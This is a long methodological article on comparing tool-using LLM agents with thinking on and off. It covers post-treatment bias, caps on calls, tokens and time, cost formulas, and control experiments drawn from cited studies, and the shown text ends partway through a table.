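Thinking has no effect, but it looks 20 points worse both among attempts with few calls and among attempts with many. A regression that adjusts for whether an attempt had few or many calls would show the same apparent 20-point harm.

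The cause is the mix of tasks in each group. With thinking off, the agent makes few calls only when a task is easy. With thinking on, a third of its few-call attempts are on hard tasks. The full runs contained the same tasks, but sorting the attempts by number of calls made the groups differ in difficulty. If thinking had increased the number of calls instead, the same sorting would have made thinking look helpful.

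Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, and an early paper on it is Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984). Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found it in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. They also demonstrated the problem in an experiment of their own. They showed online participants a short biography of a Colorado judge, and for a randomly chosen group they added that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale, but among participants who felt politically close to the judge, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative,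 so the participants who felt close to the judge after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close without reading about it.

In the 200-task example, knowing the difficulty partly fixes the comparison. Under both settings, the agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks with few calls and 20% of hard tasks with many calls. But only the thinking agent makes few calls on hard tasks, and only the non-thinking agent makes many calls on easy ones, so two of the four combinations of difficulty and call count still can't be compared across settings.

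Difficulty is also harder to know in real data. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), six models attempted difficulty-labelled tasks without tools. On average they solved 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones, not far from the invented figures. But the smallest model solved only 37.0% of the "easy" tasks, so many of them weren't easy for that model. Difficulty also affects tool use, since most of the models tested in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) called more tools on tasks that combined several steps. If difficulty still varies among tasks with the same label, comparing attempts within that label will leave some bias.

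An evaluator can avoid this problem without labels. Because both settings attempt every task, the tasks can be sorted by their call counts under both settings. In the example, the agent makes few calls on 50 tasks under both settings and solves 80% of them either way. On another 100, it makes few calls with thinking on and many with it off, and solves half of them either way. On the last 50, it makes many calls under both settings and solves 20% either way. The false effect disappears because each group contains the same tasks under both settings. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes the general method, which Frangakis and Rubin proposed for clinical trials. It is much harder to use there because each patient normally receives only one treatment. Call counts also vary between attempts at the same task, and one unlucky search can both lengthen an attempt and cause it to fail, so it is better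 to sort the tasks using one set of attempts and measure accuracy on another.

*OpenVLHarness* (2026) compares an agent that can use visual tools with the same model without them. For each tool, it makes this comparison separately on the questions where the agent called the tool and on those where it did not. It describes the results as correlational because the agent chose when to call the tool. If the gain is the same in both groups, that tool alone cannot be responsible for it.

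### Whole configurations, equal resources or one component

People who run these comparisons disagree about which effect matters, and there are good reasons for each view.

The simplest approach is to compare whole configurations as users would run them, leaving the agent free to use its tools. Users who turn thinking on also get any change it causes in the tool calls, and forcing both runs to make the same calls would test a configuration that nobody uses. For agents in general, *AlphaDiana* (2026) treats the model and harness together as the thing to evaluate. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* adds that people read the same benchmark score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the agent, and that only the last reading is well defined.

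This approach suits someone choosing a setting to deploy, who needs the total effect along with its costs. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, offer a formula for combining them:

net value per task = V × (increase in success rate) + L × (reduction in accepted wrong results) − (added cost)

Suppose thinking raises the success rate by 10 points, lowers the rate of accepted errors by 4 points and costs three cents more per task. If the value of a success, V, is $1 and the loss from accepting a wrong result, L, is $5, thinking is worth 10 + 20 − 3 = 27 cents per task. Most of that comes from the avoided errors, which a comparison of accuracy alone would miss.

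The result of comparing whole configurations may not carry over to another harness. For example, a harness that makes searching awkward may put the setting that searches more at a disadvantage. The only way to find out is to run both settings in more than one harness.

Others prefer to compare at equal resources. An agent allowed to spend more will often score higher, and the same money might have bought a second attempt or a larger model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the choice of harness changed tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight points. They recommend choosing the combination with the best pass rate under a token or time budget. Comparing at equal resources is right for someone with a fixed budget who wants to know whether thinking is a good use of it.

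It is hard to decide which resource to make equal. In Żywot and colleagues' system with sub-agents, thinking in the main model reduced the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 but only slightly increased the average time per question, from 7.9 to 8.5 seconds. Even an equal budget doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the agent can still run different searches within it.

To measure what thinking itself contributes, researchers have to isolate it. Zhang, Xu and Chen isolated the effect of planning advice in simulated retail customer service. They gave agents either a plan written for the task or shuffled words from the store's policy, with the same word count and surrounding text. The real plan raised success by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. If they had compared the plan with no added text, the difference would also have included the effect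 of a longer prompt. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) similarly notes that when prompts control the whole loop, it is hard to tell which component helped or failed.

Isolating the direct effect of thinking is useful to developers who are deciding what to improve, and to anyone who expects the tools to change. It requires an artificial situation, since an agent left alone would have chosen different calls. In the invented example with four accuracies, a company choosing between the two settings as they stand should use the ten-point total effect. A company that plans to give the model the same documents either way, without letting it search, should use a direct effect. That effect is 15 points with the documents the non-thinking agent would have found, and 20 points with those the thinking agent would have found. All three numbers are correct, so the evaluator should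 decide which one the comparison is meant to estimate before seeing any results.

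## Setting limits on calls, tokens and time

Every agent needs a limit, because a model that gets stuck may never stop by itself. The non-thinking agent that called a nonexistent video tool fifteen times in Żywot and colleagues' tests stopped only because it ran out of turns. The harness in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) ends an attempt after 250 steps or two hours. The same limit can affect the two runs in a comparison very differently. A cap on calls stops the run that makes more calls, and a cap on tokens stops the run that reasons more. A time limit can stop either, since both reasoning and tools take time.

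Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with thinking on and with thinking off. For simplicity, all the tasks in a group take the same number of calls and output tokens, and an attempt fails if the harness ends it early.

| Tasks | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 short | 2 calls, 3,000 tokens, 45 solved | 4 calls, 800 tokens, 40 solved |
| 30 medium | 5 calls, 8,000 tokens, 21 solved | 12 calls, 2,500 tokens, 15 solved |
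| 20 long | 9 calls, 16,000 tokens, 8 solved | 25 calls, 5,000 tokens, 5 solved |

If no attempt reaches a limit, the agent solves 74 tasks with thinking on and 60 with it off. Tighter limits change the gap and can reverse it. For the time limits below, the model writes 100 tokens a second.

| Limit per task | Solved, thinking on | Solved, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Loose enough for every attempt | 74 | 60 |
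| 10 calls | 74 | 40 |
| 6,000 output tokens | 45 | 60 |
| 100 seconds, with tools that take 5 seconds per call | 45 | 55 |
| 100 seconds, with tools that take 15 seconds per call | 45 | 40 |

The thinking run more than doubles its lead under the call cap but falls 15 tasks behind under the token cap. The two time limits are identical, but a slower search engine changes which run comes out ahead.

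### What happens when a cap is tight

Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, tested an agent on 258 questions about a fictional bicycle factory, with caps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tool calls. The agent finds answers by exploring a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts and data tables. Accuracy was 63.6% at a cap of 10, rose steeply up to a cap of 30 and then levelled off. When the cap rose from 10 to 30, the number of questions on which the agent ran out of calls before choosing to answer fell from 118 to 11.

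The agent still had to answer when its calls ran out, which reduced the cap's effect. With a cap of 10 calls, it got 94 questions wrong, so it must have correctly answered at least 24 of the 118 questions where it ran out of calls.

That test used only a non-thinking model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, so it doesn't show where a thinking run would have levelled off. In another test, which allowed up to 45 model calls, DeepSeek V4-Pro averaged 12.1 tool calls and scored 88.4% with thinking on, and averaged 13.4 tool calls and scored 87.2% with it off. A cap of 10 calls would have cut short attempts in both runs, probably more with thinking off.

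A cap can also stop many attempts but barely affect accuracy. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave two search agents different caps on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching.

| Model and cap on searches | Searches per question | Questions that reached the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30 | 13.77 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
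| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 | 13.95 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 | 14.24 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30 | 22.77 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 | 28.88 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 | 29.93 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

Flash ran with thinking off and Pro with a small thinking budget, but they are different models, so the table can't show the effect of thinking. It does show that the same cap can stop one agent much more often than another. A cap of 30 stopped Flash on 43% of the questions and Pro on 9%. Yet raising the cap to 100 improved Flash by only one percentage point and Pro by two. Flash presumably made most of its longest searches on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

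The table also shows that equal allowances do not ensure equal use. Pro made only 3% more searches in the third row than in the first, although its allowance was more than three times as large. If a thinking run and a non-thinking run are both capped at 100 searches, one may still make twice as many as the other.

Caps matter much more when most attempts come close to them. Liu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With a cap of 50 tool calls, it averaged 46 calls and solved 36.8% of the problems. With a cap of 70, it averaged 53.6 calls and solved 63.0%. If thinking shortened this agent's typical attempt by five or six calls, it might appear to help a lot at the lower cap and only modestly at a higher one.

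The same agent solved 55.4% of the problems under the cap of 50 when the harness kept reporting how many calls were left. It made about as many calls as before, so the improvement of almost 19 points came from using them differently. Without information about the cap, an agent can be halfway through a repair when the harness stops it. The runs with thinking on and off therefore need the same information about their limits. A thinking agent might make better use of a reminder, because it can plan how to use the remaining calls, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

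The comparison also depends on how truncated attempts are scored. In *TML-Bench* (2026), agents have 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to build a prediction model from tables of data, and an overrun counts as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a more lenient rule, under which an agent that has used up its budget can't compute anything more but can still write down the answers it has. The stricter rule is harder on an agent that drafts an answer early and keeps checking it. If thinking encourages that habit, the thinking run could lose credit for tasks it had solved.

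### Which resource to make equal

To give the two runs equal resources, an evaluator can equalise tool calls, model calls, tokens, money or waiting time. Each choice leaves the other resources uncontrolled, which often favours one setting.

An evaluator who limits tool calls first has to decide which actions count toward the limit. Wang and colleagues give an agent six problems and one shared budget, and count only computation. Running Python, compiling a program, testing it or searching text with a command such as grep uses one unit, even if the command fails. Reading a file, saving a program and recording an answer use none. This works well for their mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning problems, which mostly require computation. But a coding agent that spends most of its time reading unfamiliar files would get much of its information without using the budget.

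A command that contains several computations also counts as only one unit under this rule, so an agent gains by packing more into each command. Claude models already tend to combine operations at lower effort, so the rule could allow the low-effort run more computation within the same limit. Reasoning between calls doesn't count toward this or any other cap on tool calls, so the thinking run can use far more computing power while appearing to have the same resources.

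Counting model calls has a similar weakness. Equal numbers of calls do not mean equal tokens, delay or computation, since one reply can be far longer than another. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) note this in *Thinking Before Thinking*, which uses a cap on calls to compare two controllers for coding agents. The simple controller chooses each action in a single model call, while the "meta-reasoning" controller makes several calls to assess progress and weigh options before it assigns work. The cap covers all of these calls and those made by the agents that carry out the work, even when those agents run in parallel.

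Their runs did not use equal numbers of calls either. On ProgramBench, where an agent reconstructs a program from its documentation and behaviour, both controllers had a cap of 1,200 model calls per task. With GPT-5.5, the simple controller used about 18% of the cap. The meta-reasoning controller used roughly 89% to 101%, depending on the model. It could exceed the cap because the harness checked the budget only between rounds of work.

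A token limit covers reasoning, but it can apply to each reply or to the whole attempt. Dragic and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per reply without thinking and 8,192 with it. The higher limit makes sense because a thinking model with only 1,024 tokens could run out before it reached its tool call. *AlphaDiana* points out that giving both runs the same limit per reply would not equalise their total use, because agents make different numbers of model calls.

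A tight limit on reasoning can make thinking look harmful. *DeepTool* (2026) describes tests of a tool-using model with different thinking budgets before each step. When the budget was too small, the reasoning was shallow or incomplete, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same system without thinking, especially on harder benchmarks. Larger budgets improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. A comparison using only one small budget would have measured the harm caused by cutting the reasoning short.

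*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits both the reasoning before each action and the total. In its memory tests, an agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for at most 20 rounds, and before each action it is allowed either 128 or 1,024 of them. An agent that always gets the smaller allowance can use at most 2,560 tokens, so it never reaches the total limit. Eight of the larger allowances, used in full, would reach that limit with twelve rounds left.

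Yan and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B with each allowance on 155 questions, using three kinds of memory. The harness gave the model the long allowance whenever enough budget remained.

| Type of memory | Short allowance | Long allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Vector | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| Recursive summary | 79.4% | 83.9% |

The difference is one question in the first row and seven at its largest. Both settings involve reasoning, so this compares more thinking with less, and the result applies only to this bank. With 20,480 tokens, the agent could have received the long allowance in all 20 rounds and might have done better. The design is useful for comparing thinking settings because researchers can tell from the log whether an attempt ran short of reasoning tokens or of rounds.

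### Why extra calls cost more than they seem to

Output tokens are only part of what an agent uses, because the harness normally resends the growing conversation with each model call. If the initial prompt has p tokens and each call adds a tokens to the conversation, an agent that makes n calls one after another sends the model this many input tokens:

(n + 1) × p + a × n(n + 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per call, an agent that makes three calls sends 14,000 input tokens and one that makes eight sends 54,000. The second agent makes 2.7 times as many calls but processes 3.9 times as much input. Parallel calls reduce how often the agent resends the conversation, because several results come back before the next model call. Some harnesses also delete old results. Liu and colleagues' search agent kept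 only the most recent result, which stopped the conversation from growing with each call.

Input, output and tool fees can be added up in money, but the result depends on the provider's prices. Suppose the three-call run has thinking on and writes 6,000 output tokens, while the eight-call run has it off and writes 1,000. The harness drops the reasoning after each reply, so the input totals stay as above. At invented prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the thinking run costs 13.2 cents and the other 17.7 cents. Many providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored (caching). If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the order reverses even though the agents did the same work, and the thinking run costs 10.8 cents while the other costs 5.8.

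Liu and colleagues price new input, cached input and output separately, and add $0.001 for each tool call. Anyone who compares agents at equal cost should do the same, and should publish the prices, their date and the token counts so that readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

An agent's average token use can also be low because it uses few tokens on the tasks it fails. In one comparison in *AlphaDiana*, an agent used 0.6% fewer output tokens than the same model answering directly without tools, but it gave 140 correct answers instead of 164. It therefore used 16.5% more output tokens per correct answer.

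### Time limits and computing resources

Users notice waiting time most, and it doesn't closely follow the number of tokens. On AIME problems, *AlphaDiana* reports that Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens in a harness called OpenCode than when it answered directly, but took 49.6% longer. The elapsed time includes running the tools and waiting for the model server. For another model and harness, the output was longer but the wait was shorter.

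A tight time limit may stop the low-effort run more often than the thinking run. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a computer through its screen, some agents were slower with less reasoning. More reasoning could save enough steps to reduce the total time, even though the model wrote more at each step.

Hardware also affects scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources, which is as large as many plausible effects of thinking. The runs with thinking on and off should have the same processors, memory and number of simultaneous attempts, and the evaluator should alternate between them so that a slowdown at the model provider affects both.

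A simulated clock avoids most of these problems. *CoworkerBench* (2026) puts an agent in a simulated organisation with deadlines, and each model turn normally takes a fixed amount of simulated time, so a busy server can't make the agent miss a meeting. But long reasoning then takes no extra simulated time, which favours the thinking run. The benchmark can also advance the clock according to output tokens or measured delay, but it leaves those options off when comparing models so that every model faces the same simulated day. For a comparison of thinking settings, advancing the clock by output tokens may be better, because extra delay is one of the setting's effects.

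### Finding caps that rarely matter

For most comparisons, it is best to set limits so loose that they hardly affect the main result, then study tighter limits separately. Finding those loose limits starts with a pilot, run with thinking on and off, on tasks that are not in the main test. *AgentTime* (2026) shows how to run one. It removes the time caps and budgets that came with 18 benchmarks, lets the agent decide when it has finished, and times it from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter the record. A pilot still needs a very high emergency limit to stop attempts that get stuck.

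The pilot gives a distribution of calls, tokens and time for each setting. The evaluator can then choose one set of caps for both settings, with each cap above nearly all the values from the setting that uses more. A reasonable target is for no more than one or two attempts in a hundred to reach any cap under either setting. Limits on single replies may have to differ between settings, to leave room for reasoning when thinking is on.

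The share of attempts that hit a cap doesn't show by itself whether the cap is too low. At a cap of 30, Dragic and colleagues' agent still ran out of calls on 4% of questions, but higher caps brought no measurable gain. For Gemini 3 Flash on the software problems, raising the cap from 60 to 70 calls improved accuracy by almost ten points, so 70 was probably still too low. Doubling the chosen caps on a sample of tasks is a useful check. If accuracy rises noticeably with thinking either on or off, the caps are too tight.

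Doubling a limit can also reveal an effect that counting capped attempts would miss. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The limits affected the results even though about 91% of attempts ended with the agent's own final submission. The Claude models tended to stop after about the same share of whatever time they had, and they did better with more time. On five of the tasks, going from half the limit to the full limit raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 10 points.

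Agents like these treat the limit as an instruction about how hard to try. Even a very loose cap affects them, because they keep working longer when the cap is larger. The evaluator can leave the limit out of the prompt and enforce it as a hidden safeguard. If the agent has to know the limit, the evaluator should report it as part of the configuration, and the result applies only to that limit.

### Plotting accuracy against the budget

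Even with loose caps, the main result doesn't show how accurate the agent would be for users who can spend less. They need to see accuracy at several caps, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 calls, with a curve for each thinking setting. Each point should also show how much of the budget the agent used and how many attempts the cap stopped. Otherwise, a flat curve could mean either that extra calls don't help or that the agent never made them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, plots accuracy against cost for a similar reason.

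The evaluator can sometimes draw the whole curve from one set of runs with loose caps. If the agent doesn't know about the cap and every truncated attempt counts as a failure, an attempt that solved its task in seven calls would succeed at a cap of 10 and fail at a cap of 5. If the agent knows its budget or can give a final answer when the budget runs out, the evaluator needs new runs at each cap. In Dragic and colleagues' test, this shortcut would have marked all 118 truncated questions wrong, including at least 24 that the agent got right.

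Applying the shortcut to the invented 100 tasks gives these curves:

| Cap on output tokens | Solved, thinking on | Solved, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 45 | 55 |
| 6,000 | 45 | 60 |
| 8,000 | 66 | 60 |
| 16,000 | 74 | 60 |

| Cap on calls | Solved, thinking on | Solved, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 66 | 40 |
| 12 | 74 | 55 |
| 25 | 74 | 60 |

The curves for thinking on and thinking off cross between 6,000 and 8,000 output tokens, but they don't cross when the budget is measured in calls. Someone who saw only the second table would conclude that thinking is better at every budget. The evaluator should therefore plot results against at least two units, one that includes reasoning, such as tokens or money, and one that reflects tool use.

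The call limit can change which agent scores higher. In Dahal and colleagues' tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, the meta-reasoning controller scored 56.6% and the simple controller 62.7% when both could make 400 model calls. With 1,200 calls, the meta-reasoning controller led by 67.2% to 65.3%. Its extra deliberation had used up calls that it could not spare under the lower limit. Meta-reasoning resembles a thinking mode in that both use more computation before acting in the hope of acting better, though they are not the same.

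Cole and colleagues found a similar reversal between models. They ran six models at time limits that doubled from 1/128 of each task's full limit to the full limit. For a task with the median limit of eight hours, the shortest run lasted under four minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at the shorter limits, but Fable led 54.6% to 44.2% at the full limit. A benchmark with a single time limit would have shown only one of these rankings.

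A crossing is best reported as the range between the two caps on either side of it. Dahal and colleagues tested caps of 400, 800 and 1,200 calls, so their results can only place the crossing between two neighbouring caps. If the two curves are close together over a wide range of budgets, chance could easily move the crossing, and it is more accurate to report that the settings perform about equally at those budgets.

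### Does equality make the comparison artificial?

Many people who build agents object that requiring equal numbers of calls produces agents nobody would deploy. If an agent naturally makes three calls with thinking on and eight with it off, requiring five from each means padding one run and cutting the other short. Some methods do make agents continue past the point where they would stop. In one experiment, whenever an agent proposed an answer, Liu and colleagues told it that it still had calls left and should keep searching. This can improve accuracy, but it overrides the agent's own judgement about when to stop, which may be one of the main things thinking improves.

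Wang and colleagues instead try to restrict each model to the same degree. They set its budget at 20% or 80% of what it uses without a limit, because the same absolute limit would restrict some models much more than others. On the programming problems, the 80% budget was 28 actions for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 10 for GPT-5.5. An evaluator could set separate budgets for thinking on and thinking off in the same way. This would show how well the agent performs in each setting when it has less than it would normally use, but few users have a budget that changes when they switch thinking on.

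The objection is convincing against requiring equal use, which makes sense only for measuring the direct effect of thinking, but it is much weaker against setting an equal cap. Under a loose cap, both agents can stop whenever they like, so the comparison includes each one as people would normally run it. Tighter caps are realistic too, because companies have budgets and users have deadlines. But a company with a strict budget would probably tell its agent about it, so the points on the curve for tight caps should come from agents that know their limits. Knowing the limit can raise an agent's score. The coding agent that solved 36.8% of its problems would have solved 55.4% with a running count of its remaining calls.

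## Separating the value of thinking from the value of the tools' information

Even under fair limits, a thinking agent may score higher because it found better information or because it drew better conclusions from the same information. An evaluator can separate these explanations with control experiments, which change one part of the process and keep the rest the same. The simplest need only a changed setting or prompt, while the most demanding need new software or many extra attempts.

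### Both settings with and without tools

The cheapest control runs each thinking setting again with the tools removed. Together with the main comparison, this gives four accuracies, which show how far the value of the tools depends on thinking:

interaction = (gain from tools with thinking on) − (gain from tools with thinking off)

If the gain from thinking when the agent has tools minus the gain when it doesn't is negative, this suggests that thinking and tools partly replace each other.

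*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) used a version of this design with agents that had to find the functions a programmer would change to fix a reported bug. All the agents could search for exact text, read files and list folders. Some could also search by meaning and use a map of how the code fits together. These extra tools raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points with thinking off but only 5.2 with it on. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 7.3 and 4.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking apparently gave the smaller model some of the benefit that the extra tools would otherwise have provided.

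The four accuracies don't explain why an interaction occurs, though. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), adding the same tools to agents that operate a computer raised the score of a reasoning model and lowered that of a non-reasoning one. The non-reasoning model ignored the spreadsheet tools, called tools that did not exist and more often declared a task finished too early. Its main problem was getting tool results, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that reasoning helps a model interpret them.

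An agent without tools may also behave differently from one that has tools and doesn't call them. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, with and without a related tool that could not answer them. The models got 98.2% right without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of attempts. It could name an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. If one thinking setting is more prone to this mistake, the four runs will show an interaction that isn't caused by the information tools return.

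The evaluator also has to remove the tools from the harness, because a model may call them even when told not to. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Qwen3-32B still made 451 calls on 2,250 tasks after the prompt told it not to use any tools. On tasks that depend on outside information, both runs without tools may score close to zero, in which case this control shows very little.

### The tool's report in the prompt

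For slightly more work, the evaluator can run the tool in advance and put its result in the prompt. The model no longer has to decide whether to make a call or how to word it. It starts with the same information whether thinking is on or off, so any remaining gap in performance comes from how it uses that information.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used this control in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* to find out whether tools make comparisons between models more stable when a question's wording changes. They tested six open-weight models on about 2,200 questions in five domains: molecules, graphs (networks of nodes), music notation, financial tables and mathematics. Each question had five wordings that asked for the same answer.

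Models answered the same questions under matched conditions, either straight away or after writing out their reasoning. They had working tools, tools that returned "no information" for every call, or no tools but the right tool's report in the prompt. This table gives average accuracy on the 504 molecule questions, which ask for properties such as the number of atoms other than hydrogen.

| | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3 30B |
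|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 43% | 52% | 38% | 42% | 50% | 49% |
| Written reasoning, no tools | 52% | 57% | 46% | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| Tools that return nothing | 44% | 51% | 33% | 42% | 45% | 49% |
| Working tools | 92% | 75% | 94% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Report in the prompt | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The tools raised accuracy greatly because of the information in their reports. When the tools returned nothing, accuracy was close to that of direct answers. But the models did not always get that information. Phi-4 called a tool in only half of its attempts, which is why it scored so much lower with tools than with the report in its prompt. When a model did call a tool, it was right 97% to 100% of the time under every wording, so its accuracy was higher when it called tools more often.

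For some models, the call rate depended heavily on the wording; Qwen3-8B's varied by 43 percentage points. On one question, it called the atom-counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong. With the report in its prompt, it answered correctly under all five.

This made comparisons between models unreliable. With tools, one model's lead over another on the molecule questions shifted by a median of 17 points depending on the wording. In four of the 15 pairs, each model led by more than five points under some wording, which happened in no pair without tools. With the reports supplied, the median shift was 2 points. The high scores don't fully explain that stability. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced 27% of the molecule reports with wrong ones, accuracy fell by about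 25 points, but the comparisons were at least as stable as with direct answers.

The tools were less useful when they returned only intermediate results. On tables and mathematics, most of the models did worse with tools than when they wrote out their reasoning without them.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski varied the wording of the questions, not the thinking setting, so using their conditions to compare thinking on and off is a natural extension of their method. If the two settings differ by ten points with tools and by one point with the reports supplied, most of the gap probably comes from obtaining the information. The evaluator would have to score both settings in the same way. On the graph questions, comparisons were much less stable when the researchers took the answer from the model's first token than from a line beginning "ANSWER:". First-token scoring also doesn't work for a thinking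 run, so the evaluator shouldn't use it for the non-thinking run.

If a supplied report contains the answer, thinking can look worthless. Every model in the table scored at least 98% with the report, so there was almost no room for thinking to improve the score. Supplying a report is a more informative control when the model still has to compare sources or calculate something from them.

Models may also treat text in a prompt differently from a tool result. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes tests of whether Claude Opus 5 would repeat a false code in a made-up lookup task. It did so in 7 of 24 trials when the code arrived as a tool result and in none of 24 when it appeared as an earlier statement by the assistant. But when the prompt announced both kinds of record in advance, the model repeated the false code in 60 of 60 trials with plain text and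 57 of 60 with a tool result. The way a prompt introduces a report evidently has a large effect on the model's response, so the introduction needs to be the same with thinking on and off.

### Tools that return nothing useful

The evaluator can also leave the tools in place but remove the useful information from their results. The agent sees the same tool descriptions and can still call the tools, so the difference in performance between working and empty tools measures the value of the information. Running both versions with thinking on and off shows whether thinking increases that value.

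This control worked well on the molecule questions, but on the financial tables, four of the models kept calling the empty tools until they ran out of calls in 17% to 68% of their attempts. Their scores therefore also reflected a pointless search that working tools would have prevented. A model with thinking on might stop calling the empty tools sooner, and the measured benefit of thinking would then include an advantage that hardly matters in normal use.

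Bellam's placebo was more realistic. The extra search tools returned real code in the usual format, but the code was picked at random from the same project. With thinking off, the placebo tools made no detectable difference to seven of the nine models compared with having no extra tools, but they misled the other two. Gemma 4 E2B scored 8.1 points higher with the real tools than without them, but 12.5 points higher than with the placebo, so the placebo comparison overstated what the real tools added.

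Agents whose tools return no information also keep any benefit they get from reasoning inside a call, as with Anthropic's think tool. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) suggests that the value of even an ordinary call may depend little on its result.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, separated the call from its result by editing the trajectories of two agents that answer questions about images. One version kept the call and blanked the result, and another kept the result and deleted the call. The model then gave its final answer from the edited record. With only its calls, the agent DeepEyesV2 had the same outcome (right or wrong) as in its normal run on 90.0% of questions about real-world scenes. With only the results, the figure was 82.8%, almost the same as with no tools. What this agent wrote in its calls seems to have mattered more than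 what it got back. The other agent, Thyme, matched its normal run about equally well either way, so the pattern is not general.

### Requiring a call before an answer

If one setting rarely calls a tool, the harness can reject any answer that comes without a call. Both settings then have at least one tool result, so the decision whether to call a tool no longer contributes to the gap between them, although the quality of their queries still does.

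Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with three models, rejecting the first answer given without a tool call in each attempt. On the molecule questions, Qwen3-8B's call rate rose from 84% to 99%, but Phi-4's rose only from 50% to 77% and Llama's from 89% to 91%, because both often answered without a call again. Other changes worked better. Changing the description of the tools raised all three models' call rates to at least 94%. Replacing the researchers' plain-text call format with the models' own made Qwen3-8B, Llama and Mistral Small call a tool in every attempt. These changes are worth trying before forcing calls, and the call rate is worth checking afterwards whichever method is used.

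Requiring a call can show how much an agent loses by not using its tools. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with no tool, with a required call and with the model free to choose. When free to choose, Mistral Small never searched the web for facts about an entity, such as a person or organisation, and scored 0.70 out of 1. It scored 0.83 when a search was required.

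But required calls can make answers worse. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers into low, middle and high accuracy. Of the 150 that were highly accurate without a search, 48 dropped to a lower group when the model had to search, while 154 of the other 350 moved up. Forcing calls therefore puts a thinking setting at a disadvantage if it would have correctly skipped the search. It also doesn't equalise the number of calls between agents that already make several on every task.

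### How much of the gap goes with the call rate

In their one check of thinking mode, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that Qwen3-8B called a tool in 84% of its molecule attempts with thinking off and 12% with it on. On the graph questions, the rates were 81% and 18%. With thinking on, the model mostly reasoned towards an answer instead of calling a tool. Żywot and colleagues saw similar failures, in which a thinking model did a calculation itself and confidently gave a wrong answer, while the non-thinking model used the code tool and got it right.

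The size of the drop may be partly due to a limit of 2,048 thinking tokens. When Qwen3-8B answered the molecule questions without tools, this limit cut short 84% of its thinking. A higher limit might have produced a different call rate.

A simple formula connects call rates like these to accuracy. Let c be the call rate, a1 the accuracy of attempts with at least one call and a0 the accuracy of attempts without one. Then:

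accuracy = a0 + c × (a1 − a0)

This is always true, because overall accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. The example below uses Qwen3-8B's real call rates on molecules, but invented values for a1 and a0.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate, c | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy with a call, a1 (invented) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
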